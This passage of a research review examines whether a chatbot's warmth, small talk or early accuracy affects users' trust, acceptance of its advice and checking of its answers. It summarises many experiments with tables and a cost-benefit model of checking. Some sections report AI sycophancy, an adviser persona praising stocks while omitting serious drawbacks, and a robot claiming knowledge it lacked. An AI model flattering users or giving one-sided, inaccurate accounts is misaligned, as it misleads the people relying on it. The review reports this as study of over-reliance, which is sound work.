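The warm chatbot may also have stayed warm during the dilemma. The answers were pre-written, but Dolan does not mention whether the warm and competent chatbots used the same wording. If the warm chatbot kept using emojis while it discussed who should die, the result may reflect its tone at that point rather than a carry-over from the first impression.

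Three other features limit what the experiment can show about friendliness. It included no neutral chatbot, so the warm version may have raised trust at low stakes, or the formal version may have lowered it. The dilemmas had no correct answer. Participants also rated the chatbot without having to act on its recommendations.

### Small talk before a task

The first experiments with small talk used on-screen characters. One was REA, a virtual estate agent that Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell studied. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) reports that extroverted participants found REA more trustworthy when it made small talk. Finding an agent trustworthy is stronger evidence of trust than liking it, but weaker evidence than taking its advice on a house.

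Hoegen and colleagues also found a difference between users when 30 people talked to a voice agent for 15 to 20 minutes. One version adapted its pace, pitch and choice of words to the user. People who spoke in a considerate style, with longer pauses and fewer interruptions, found this version more trustworthy, while people with a faster and more involved style were indifferent. The result for considerate speakers comes from only 14 people, five of whom used the ordinary version. The adaptation also continued throughout the conversation, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a first impression. Still, both experiments suggest that a friendly manner can raise trust in some users and not others, a difference that an average can hide.

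In *Listen to My Body*, Artstein, Traum and colleagues (2017) measured what people did after small talk. Their 40 participants ranked items by their usefulness after a crash in the desert or on the moon, discussed the ranking with an artificial agent and then ranked the items again. The researchers measured the agent's influence by how much closer each participant's ranking moved to the agent's. The distance between two rankings depends on how many pairs of items they put in opposite orders. Ten items make 45 pairs, and a participant who disagreed with the agent about 20 of them at first and 14 afterwards would have moved six pairs closer.

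Each participant did one of these survival ranking tasks with an unfamiliar agent. They then had an ice-breaker with a second agent, which asked seven questions about topics such as music and travel, commented on the replies and told short anecdotes about itself. They did the next task with the second agent. One agent was Nao, a small humanoid robot, and the other was a virtual woman who was only a voice during the ranking tasks. A hidden operator chose both agents' lines from the same script.

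Participants moved further towards the ranking of the agent they had chatted with. The effect was moderate, at about 0.46 standard deviations, calculated from the published test. The experiment comes close to testing whether a first impression carries over to later trust, because the small talk ended before the advice began and both agents argued for the same ranking.

However, the familiar agent always came second. By then participants had practised the task and heard one agent give sensible arguments, which might have made them more willing to listen to another. Artstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In a final task, participants discussed with both agents at once which artworks to save from a museum fire, and the agent from the ice-breaker had no significant advantage. That comparison avoids the order problem, although participants had some experience of both agents by then.

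The experiment cannot show whether small talk leads to over-reliance, because the agents never argued for something false. Their survival rankings came from expert consensus, so participants who moved towards them were generally moving towards better answers. If the small talk did increase the agents' influence, it may have helped those participants. In the art task, the rankings were a matter of taste.

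### When mistakes follow the small talk

*Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) had a better control for small talk. The analysis covered 198 people in the United States and Japan who did the moon task and then the art task with the same Nao robot. Between the tasks, some participants had an ice-breaker with the robot, while the others answered the same personal questions from a separate recorded-style voice that didn't react or tell stories.

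For some participants, the robot then made conversational mistakes in the art task. It asked them to repeat themselves, answered a different question or did not answer. It made about one mistake for every two things it said, far more than a user would see from a current chatbot.

The mistakes reduced the robot's influence on American participants only after an ice-breaker, and on Japanese participants only when there had been no ice-breaker. Lucas and colleagues suggest that for the Americans, the ice-breaker prolonged a run of good performance, so the mistakes stood out more. This would fit the finding that people give extra weight to bad news about an employee who started well. They suggest that for the Japanese participants, building rapport before a task may be a normal requirement, and meeting it may have reduced the effect of the mistakes.

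This pattern needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. The test for a difference between the countries gave *p* = .059, just above the usual .05 cutoff for significance, and each of the eight groups had about 25 people. The American half is also not new evidence, because its participants came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018), which varied whether the robot made its mistakes in the first task, the second or neither.

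The mistakes were also easy to notice. People can tell when a robot has ignored a question, but a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen can be polite, fluent and relevant, so it may go unnoticed and cause no backlash.

### A large rise in rapport

In *See You Later, Alligator*, 58 participants built a structure from plastic pipes while an industrial robot arm fetched the parts they asked for. The robot's small talk raised rapport, but it began only after a participant's third request.

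The rise in rapport was very large, about 2.5 standard deviations when calculated from the published test result. But participants who had heard the small talk did not report being significantly keener to keep working with the robot or significantly less bored. They also took longer to finish because they spent more time idle. The researchers did not measure trust or give participants any advice to follow, but the other ratings suggest that people can feel much more rapport with a machine without viewing it more favorably in every way.

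In interviews, individual participants made single remarks that hint at how small talk could affect belief. One had mentioned some misplaced holiday photographs, and the robot sympathised and added that memories were what counted. The participant called this reply "really intelligent", suggesting that users can mistake sympathy for intelligence. Another felt bad about ending the conversation, apparently feeling obliged to be polite. A third asked the robot whether it was the one that stood near a certain building, and it answered that it probably was, although it had no way of knowing. The researchers recommended telling participants afterwards that such replies might be inaccurate.

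In *You Might Like It* (Pineda, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023), 20 people did similar work with a robot arm. They became less inclined to prolong their conversations with the robot after an automated voice first told them that their team had to improve.

### Starting with right or wrong answers

Experiments on early accuracy change when the system's errors occur but keep its manner the same. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name that an AI system had supposedly given it. Nineteen of the names were correct. Some participants saw all the correct names first, while others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

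The analysis covered 111 people. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about insects. For these novices, the order made no significant difference. They trusted the system in either case and overestimated its accuracy.

The order affected trust among people who knew about insects. If they saw the correct names first, their trust began high and fell as errors appeared. If they saw the errors first, their trust began low and rose only slightly, even though every name in the last part of the session was correct. Of the 27 people in this group, eight said their trust had grown a little and 11 said they had not trusted the system at all. One noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

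Nourani and colleagues compared the average of each person's eight trust ratings, which was much higher among the knowledgeable participants who saw the correct names first. That comparison exaggerates how long a first impression lasts, because even someone who trusted the system exactly as much as its record so far deserved would have given higher ratings along the way if the correct names came first.

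| Photographs seen | Correct so far, right names first | Correct so far, wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Over the eight ratings, the record so far averages about 80% in one order and 17% in the other, so even an unbiased judge would seem strongly biased.

Judgements at the end are a better test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 names. Knowledgeable participants who had started with the correct names still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy, so the early names had some lasting influence. On the closing trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055) when knowledgeable participants and novices were analysed together.

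The user on warfarin is in the same position as the novices. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments, similarly found that when nobody told participants the right answers, an AI adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right.

### House-hunting over three sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, tested the effect of an AI system's early accuracy over several days and recorded what people did with its advice. The 201 participants attended three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two tasks, such as finding a student a shared room for €300 a month or less where he could register his address. Only one of the 12 homes on the website met all the requirements. Participants could search by themselves or ask the AI system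 for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements before submitting it.

In each of the three sessions, the system was either right in both tasks or wrong in both. The researchers used all eight possible sequences and gave participants a trust questionnaire after each session.

When only one session was accurate, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. As in the insect experiment, part of this gap would appear even if people gave every session equal weight, because the average includes ratings from before the later sessions. When two sessions were accurate, their order made no significant difference. Among people whose first session was inaccurate and whose next two were accurate, trust rose after each accurate session.

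The records of what participants submitted are more revealing. Tolmeijer and colleagues report, for each sequence and task, how many of the people who looked at the system's suggestion went on to submit it. Averaging those shares by whether the first session was accurate gives this picture:

| System in session 1 | Right suggestions submitted, session 2 | Wrong suggestions submitted, session 2 | Right suggestions submitted, session 3 | Wrong suggestions submitted, session 3 |
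|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 37% | 84% | 13% |
| Wrong | 58% | 9% | 66% | 10% |

In the second session, people who had started with good advice were about four times as likely to submit a wrong suggestion as people who had started with bad advice, but hardly more likely to submit a right one. A good start had increased over-reliance but barely reduced under-reliance. By the third session, the gap for wrong suggestions had nearly closed, and people with a good start were now more willing to accept right ones.

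Each share is a simple average over about 7 to 22 people, so the change from the second session to the third could be partly chance. But the 28-percentage-point gap for wrong suggestions in the second session is large and a direct sign of carry-over into behaviour. The system had earned some trust, though, and nobody has shown that a merely friendly first session would have the same effect.

People may also read a description of a system's ability before they use it. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) told people that a system for practising job interviews ran on either a basic AI model or a more advanced one. Those who had read about the advanced model agreed more with its output, rated it more favourably and were more willing to use its advice. This is consistent with the mock interviews in which an applicant's ranking affected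 later judgements more reliably than early efforts to impress. Chu and colleagues also cite research in which early errors caused a lasting drop in people's reliance on a system, while later errors caused only a brief one.

### The first conversation and the following weeks

An impression of one chatbot might also affect how people see other AI systems. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others had none.

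The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot and more inclined to enjoy it, but also more critical and realistic about what it could do. A halo effect would have moved both opinions in the same direction. These people seem to have liked the chatbot more while judging its abilities less highly, or at least more soberly.

The conversation had little effect on views of AI in general. Participants' hopes for what AI could do for society did not change, nor did their fears about its more abstract or speculative uses. They did become less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, which could matter to someone who later asks a chatbot about their medication. But the comparison group had no conversation, so the results reflect contact with a chatbot and cannot be attributed to its friendliness. The participants were also newer to the technology than most people who use a chatbot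 now.

In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) followed 242 people in the Netherlands over 15 weekdays. Participants could ask a friendly text assistant for a recipe. It greeted them, asked how they were and wished them a delicious day. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade.

Trust in the assistant barely changed, with scores of 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 out of 7. Attitudes to the lemonade improved from 4.55 to 4.91. People who trusted the assistant more than they usually did on day 10 had a better opinion of the brand than they usually did on day 15, but this link did not appear between days 5 and 10. Higher trust also did not predict a later rise in how likely people were to consider buying the lemonade.

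Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion needs some interaction and does not happen at first sight. This is hard to establish because they first asked about trust on day 5, when most participants had already used the assistant several times. Any effect of the first greeting on trust had happened by then, and the flat scores afterwards could mean that people formed an opinion early and kept it. Participants may also have come to like the lemonade more simply because they kept hearing about it. Since every participant used the same friendly assistant, the experiment cannot show whether a less friendly one would have promoted the brand less effectively.

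### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI system stops being friendly before it starts giving answers, some right and some wrong, and researchers record whether people accept them. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these features.

| Experiment | Did the friendly talk end before the advice? | Did researchers record whether people followed the advice? | Was some advice right and some wrong? |
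|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhao | Unclear | No, they used ratings | No, the dilemmas had no correct answer |
| Artstein and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, it was expert advice or a matter of taste |
| Lucas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, the mistakes were in conversation |
| *See You Later, Alligator* | No | No | The robot gave no advice |
| Yazan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Yazan and colleagues measured the most useful outcome, but the warm version of their chatbot stayed warm throughout. Participants agreed more with the warm version's wrong answers. They also agreed somewhat more with its right answers, but that difference could have been due to chance.

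## Whether a warm tone throughout makes people follow advice

A chatbot that opens with sympathy usually stays sympathetic while it gives advice. Experiments that keep the tone warm throughout are therefore closer to ordinary use, but they cannot separate the effect of the first impression from the effect of the warmth that follows. Some of them recorded what people decided as well as how much they trusted the system. The questions in the experiments below often had no right answer, and when they did, participants had no practical way to establish it.

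### The flood budget

Yazan and colleagues invented a city, Harborview, that was considering StormShield, a set of barriers that would adjust automatically when sensors predicted a change in water level. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services.

1. Participants decided whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.
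2. They questioned an AI assistant, built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.
3. They made the decision and rated their confidence again.
4. They answered questions about how far they trusted the assistant.

The assistant used the same pre-written counterarguments with everyone. It never told participants to reject the budget, but it ended each answer by encouraging them to reconsider it.

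The researchers varied the assistant's tone and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. This gave four versions, each with 100 to 103 participants.

The researchers measured the assistant's influence in two ways. The confidence shift was a person's confidence in the experts before the chat minus their confidence afterwards, so someone who went from 70 to 58 would have a shift of 12 points. The changed decision was the share of people who approved the budget at first and rejected it after the chat.

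| Assistant | Average confidence shift | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

Without tailoring, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, contrary to the friendly-chatbot prediction. Warmth reduced the confidence shift by 7.7 points (*p* = .022) after adjustment for participants' personality, AI literacy and chatbot use.

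The 7.7-point reduction appeared only when the assistant did not tailor its explanations. When it did, the warm version shifted confidence by 4.0 points more than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced the shift by only 1.9 points (*p* = .43). The 7.7-point estimate may also be too high. The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect an effect of about 9.5 points, and significant effects smaller than a study can reliably detect are often overestimated.

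Decisions hardly differed between the four versions. In each one, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected it moved the other way, so nearly all the movement was towards the assistant's side. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it cannot show how many people would have switched anyway.

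### Why warmth might have weakened the argument

Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. They cite research in which smiling emoticons in formal messages lowered the sender's perceived competence without making the sender seem warmer. Participants in the flood experiment did rate the warm assistant as warmer than the neutral one (5.37 against 4.24 out of 7) when neither tailored its answers. It is unknown whether they also found it less competent, because the three questions on the "competent trust" scale were about whether the assistant was unbiased, honest and of integrity, not whether it understood flood barriers.

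Those questions are a better test of another suggestion, that participants took the praise as an attempt to persuade them. Someone who heard "Great question" as a sales technique should rate the assistant as less honest. The warm assistant did score lower on honesty, at 4.87 against 5.09, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant seemed manipulative.

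Neither explanation easily accounts for the tailored versions, in which the warm assistant used the same greetings and emojis but was no less persuasive than the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues propose that references to a participant's background suited a warm assistant but seemed out of place from a neutral one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also point out that the neutral assistants already seemed fairly warm, with an average rating of 4.49, above the midpoint of the scale. That could explain why extra warmth did not raise trust, but not why the warm assistant was less persuasive. In the Gemini experiment, too, raising warmth from medium to maximal made no clear difference to trust.

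The warm answers were also easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for readability, warmth no longer had a significant effect on the confidence shift. The instructions to be warm changed both tone and readability, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### A cheerful financial adviser

One study seems to show the reverse, with users favouring a friendlier adviser that helped them less. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared an extroverted, agreeable AI adviser with one that was conscientious, reserved and more anxious. The analysis covered 31 people, who each tried both.

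Each participant played a fictional investor, such as someone who wanted steady dividends. They discussed four stocks with the adviser, then ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already ranked the stocks by how well they suited that investor. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The average correlation was 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one. Even so, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one (*p* = .005).

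The evidence that participants trusted the extroverted adviser more is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Emotional trust, measured by a single question about feeling content to rely on the adviser, was almost the same for both advisers across all participants (5.15 and 5.04). It was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, *p* = .034). Trust in the advisers' knowledge did not differ significantly in either analysis.

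The gap in ranking quality is also uncertain. Takayanagi and colleagues do not report a significance test for it, and a ranking of four stocks is a coarse measure. Swapping two neighbouring stocks lowers the correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.8.

More importantly, the extroverted adviser emphasized the strengths of each investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account. An adviser that praises every stock gives its client little basis for choosing between them. Seven participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other as analytical but less confident, so they may have been responding to confidence as much as to friendliness. The study is good evidence that people can prefer an adviser that serves them worse, but it does not show that a friendly tone makes the same advice more convincing.

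### Supportive and companion-like chatbots

In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su tried to vary the style of the advice but not its content. The 227 participants read about a woman who asked a chatbot about either a security alert on her Google account or wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot replied with either a precise list of steps or a supportive message that contained similar steps. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place.

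The supportive reply raised emotional trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .044). It also seemed to lower trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability by 0.26 points, though this could be due to chance (*p* = .079). In Su's analysis, each extra point of competence-based trust predicted 0.63 more points of intention to follow the advice, while each extra point of emotional trust predicted only 0.08 more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

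On these figures, a supportive tone could increase trust without making people more likely to follow advice. The gain in emotional trust would add about 0.03 points to intention (0.36 × 0.08), and the loss of competence-based trust would subtract about 0.16 (0.26 × 0.63). Both changes are tiny, and the link between trust and intention may not be causal.

Emotional trust predicted intention in the low-risk stories, such as when Anna was a student who had received a general notice about data breaches, but not in the high-risk stories, such as when someone had already tried to get into her accounts. A user who thinks a question about a headache is minor may therefore give more weight to the chatbot's kindness than one who knows the danger.

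However, the supportive reply was much longer and asked Anna several questions before giving any steps. Participants rated it only slightly more supportive than the precise one (5.69 against 5.36). They also reported intentions on behalf of someone else, which is weaker evidence than a decision of their own.

Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, measured how far people moved towards a chatbot's advice on four moral dilemmas. In one, a junior accountant has to decide whether to report her mentor for misreporting expenses. The 108 participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, received advice that differed from their answer by about 15 to 20 points, and could then revise it. Oleksa calculated the weight of advice:

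weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − advice)

Someone who starts at 60, receives advice to choose 40 and ends at 55 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means full acceptance.

The average weight was 0.26 for a warm chatbot, 0.19 for a neutral one and 0.14 for a companion-like one that used "we" and treated the dilemma as a shared problem. None of these differences was significant. Participants didn't find the warm chatbot any warmer than the neutral one, so the experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's instructions more than the effect of feeling warmth from it.

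People who talked to the warm chatbot typically took three turns instead of one, but those who took more turns did not move further towards the advice.

Among people less sure of their first answer, the warm chatbot had a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the neutral one (*p* = .031). Oleksa treats this as a lead for later research because it was one of about sixteen comparisons, enough for chance alone to produce roughly one result below .05. However, the finding fits the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which warmth increased acceptance mainly when people were uncertain.

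### Warmth and agreement

Warmth and sycophancy affect trust differently. A warm chatbot can say "I'm sorry you're in pain" and still tell the user that she is wrong about ibuprofen, whereas a sycophantic one would agree with her. The two traits often occur together, since training models to be warm also made them more likely to endorse false beliefs.

The clearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight turns. The system either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, endorsement raised trust in the system's capability by 0.43 points, trust in its integrity by 0.45 and willingness to return to it by 0.61.

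Part of that gap may come from people rating a system lower because it criticised them. The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Another of the experiments, with 804 people, varied agreement and tone separately. Participants read a reply that endorsed or criticised someone's actions, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement again increased trust and willingness to return. The warm style by itself had no detectable effect on either.

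Agreement raised trust in the system's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral, but the estimated increase was almost zero when the style was warm. This difference was only just statistically significant.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either praised participants or stayed neutral, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. The researchers asked participants how authentic it seemed.

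| Chatbot's tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

*Perceived authenticity, out of 7*

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it both praised people and agreed with them. Either may be believable without the other, but together they look like flattery. In Sun and Wang's statistical model, lower authenticity was associated with lower trust.

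A chatbot that praised people and still gave both sides had one of the higher scores for authenticity, which weakens the idea that praise alone made the flood assistant seem manipulative. The comparison is imperfect because the flood assistant presented only one side and did not know what the participant had decided, so it could not deliberately agree or disagree.

Agreement can also make a system seem warmer. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Shared opinions were more strongly linked to trust than similar personalities were. So if a survey finds that people trust the chatbots they consider warm, agreement could have caused both ratings.

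### Why trust and decisions can diverge

In the flood experiment, people with more agreeable personalities trusted the assistant more but were less likely to follow its advice. They may have been inclined to think well of everyone involved, including the experts. Trust in one adviser does little to predict a decision if the user trusts an opposing adviser just as much.

People can also accept an argument without trusting its source. A participant might doubt the assistant's honesty but find its point about other public services convincing. All four versions made the same points, so a participant persuaded by those points would switch regardless of the assistant's tone.

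A yes-or-no decision also changes only when a person's confidence crosses a threshold. Suppose a participant will approve the budget if her confidence in the experts is above 50. Her decision stays the same if her confidence falls from 80 to 68, but changes if it falls from 52 to 49. Two groups can therefore have different average shifts in confidence even when the same number of people in each change their decision.

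The wording of the questions was another reason that confidence in the experts and approval of the budget could differ. Participants decided whether to approve the budget "as is", so someone could respect the experts and still want to spend less. Participants who talked to the neutral, untailored assistant still had an average confidence in the experts of 55 out of 100 afterward, although most of them now rejected the budget.

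People can also trust two advisers equally when one helps much more than the other. In another part of the financial study, 29 people compared an adviser that had information about the investor's preferences with one that had none. When the first adviser understood those preferences, the correlation between participants' stock rankings and the expert's was 0.48, against 0.11 with the second adviser. When it misunderstood them, the correlation fell to −0.23, so participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks. But across all 29 people, average trust in the two advisers' knowledge was identical, at 5.69 out of 7.

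Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the final decision, so people who had just sided with the assistant might have rated it as honest to justify their choice. Even if the influence ran entirely from trust to decisions, it was modest. In their model, one more point on the "competent trust" scale was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the chance that a typical initial approver would switch. A warm tone that raised this trust by 0.3 points would change the decisions of about two people in a hundred.

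### What these studies could have missed

A nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of which effects remain plausible. The intervals below come from the published averages and estimates. For the flood experiment, they combine the tailored and untailored versions.

| Outcome | Warm minus neutral | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust in the flood assistant, out of 7 | +0.03 | −0.27 to +0.33 |
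| "Competent trust" in the flood assistant, out of 7 | −0.07 | −0.33 to +0.19 |
| Initial approvers who switched | −0.2 percentage points | −12 to +11 points |
| Weight of advice in Oleksa's dilemmas | +0.07 | −0.08 to +0.21 |

The flood experiment makes it unlikely that a warm tone has a large effect on decisions, at least for this kind of warmth and task. In the house-hunting experiment, a first session with accurate advice raised acceptance of wrong suggestions in the next session by 28 percentage points. If greetings and emojis had an effect of that size, Yazan and colleagues would almost certainly have found it.

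These studies could easily have missed an effect of five points in either direction. Oleksa's experiment is even less conclusive, because the upper end of its interval would mean that warmth doubled the chatbot's influence.

Small effects still matter for a system with many users. Researchers would need about 1,500 initial approvers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point increase in the share who follow the advice. The flood experiment had 151 with a warm assistant and 140 with a neutral one.

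## What changes when users can check an answer

Participants who discussed the flood budget or a moral dilemma with a chatbot could not look up a fact that would prove it right or wrong. The user on warfarin can check an answer about ibuprofen by phoning a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the box, which usually tells people on blood thinners to ask a doctor first. If she reads the leaflet before she takes the tablets, the friendly chat may do her no harm, however much it raised her opinion of the chatbot.

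But the fact that she can check does not mean that a check will save her. A check corrects a wrong answer only if four things happen:

1. A source with the right answer exists, and the user can reach it.
2. She decides to consult it.
3. The source settles the matter.
4. She changes her answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows how many errors can remain after users check answers. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers included links to real pages, most of which were accurate and relevant.

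When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, participants clicked a link 25% of the time. After clicking, they gave the right answer 37% of the time but usually still agreed with Theta's mistake. So participants both clicked a link and answered correctly for about 9% of the wrong answers with links (0.25 × 0.37).

People who did not click were right 24% of the time. The gap of 13 percentage points may overstate the benefit of clicking, because participants chose whether to click, and the more careful ones may have clicked more often. But the researchers controlled which answers had links. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68%, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the errors.

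### When a check is worth the trouble

Someone who weighs the costs and benefits would check an answer when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is how likely she thinks the answer is to be right, *L* is what she would lose by acting on a wrong answer, and *C* is the time and effort needed to check an answer.

Suppose *L* is 10 and *C* is 3. If she thinks the chatbot has a 60% chance of being right, she expects to lose 4 by not checking, so she checks. If a friendly chat raises her estimate to 80%, she expects to lose only 2, so she doesn't check and misses the chance to correct that estimate.

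With these numbers, she stops checking once *p* rises above 70%. Friendliness changes her decision only if it moves her past that point. A user who goes from 40% to 60% still checks, and one who goes from 85% to 95% would not have checked anyway. Friendliness could therefore raise users' belief in the answers with little effect on how many of them check.

Whether users check an answer also depends on how much harm they think a mistake could cause. If the user on warfarin knew that a mistake could cause serious bleeding, she would read the leaflet even if she thought the chatbot was 99% reliable. A warm impression is most likely to keep users from checking when they underestimate the danger.

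The rule assumes that a check will always reveal an error if there is one. If a search would reveal only half of all errors, its expected benefit halves. At *p* = 60%, the check would then save her 2 on average and cost her 3, so it would make sense to skip it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a fuller version of the rule for someone who looks for mistakes in AI drafts. In one example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. If the true rate is 5% but the reader believes it is 0.5%, she will not check at all.

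Misplaced trust can look like efficiency in this model. When drafts are wrong often enough that even a trusting reader does some checking, a reader who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but she is 33.5 minutes worse off once the mistakes she missed are counted. A reader who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes.

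Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked nine figures in each brief. When their instructions understated the error rate tenfold, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. The reviewers' instructions stated explicit costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave.

### Mazes and bonuses

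People respond to how hard an answer is to check and to what they stand to gain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits was the right way out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

Participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which were easy to solve without help. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the AI highlighted its route, because they could see where the line went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size, presumably because it took too much effort to follow.

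In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results support the parts of the rule that concern *L* and *C*. They do not show what a friendly manner does to *p*, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant by not giving the AI any human traits and not telling participants how accurate it was.

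*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that tiny differences in how well workers can verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour, even if every worker rationally weighs the effort of checking against its benefit. Users may therefore stop checking answers even if they are not gullible.

### A warm chatbot with the web open

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues tested whether warmth affects checking. Their 199 participants answered six questions as follows:

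1. The page showed a question, four options and the chatbot's answer, with links to its sources.
2. The participant could message the chatbot, press a button for Google results, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.
3. The participant chose an answer and rated their confidence, their familiarity with the topic and how difficult the question seemed for the chatbot.
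4. After all six questions, the participant rated the chatbot's warmth and their own trust in chatbots for finding information.

Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers created the warm answers by having the warm version rewrite the neutral ones. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 out of 7 for friendliness and the neutral version 4.78.

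The financial reward for checking was small. Participants were paid £12.50 an hour and received ten pence per question, which the paper describes in one place as a reward for accuracy. Someone who thought the chatbot had a 60% chance of being right could expect to gain four pence from a check that always found the right answer, about what they earned in 12 seconds. Yet 72% of participants opened at least one outside page, so most must have cared about something besides the money, such as getting the answer right.

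People probably check less than this in ordinary life, where they do not usually have a researcher's search button below each answer. Many people also left the study when they learned they would have to install the extension. The researchers excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have been the most over-reliant users in the study.

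Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. 82 people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some. Kim and colleagues found a similar split. Of their 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked one on every question that had one.

Warmth did not significantly predict any kind of checking. The table shows the estimated odds ratio for each kind, where the odds are the chance that a user checks divided by the chance that they do not. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means that warmth went with less checking.

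| What the participant did | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messaged the chatbot | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.5 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.8 |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.1 |

The estimate for ordinary websites is in the direction the cost rule predicts, but these intervals are so wide that the data are compatible with a large decrease in checking, no effect or a large increase. So many participants checked every answer or none that few could have been swayed by friendliness.

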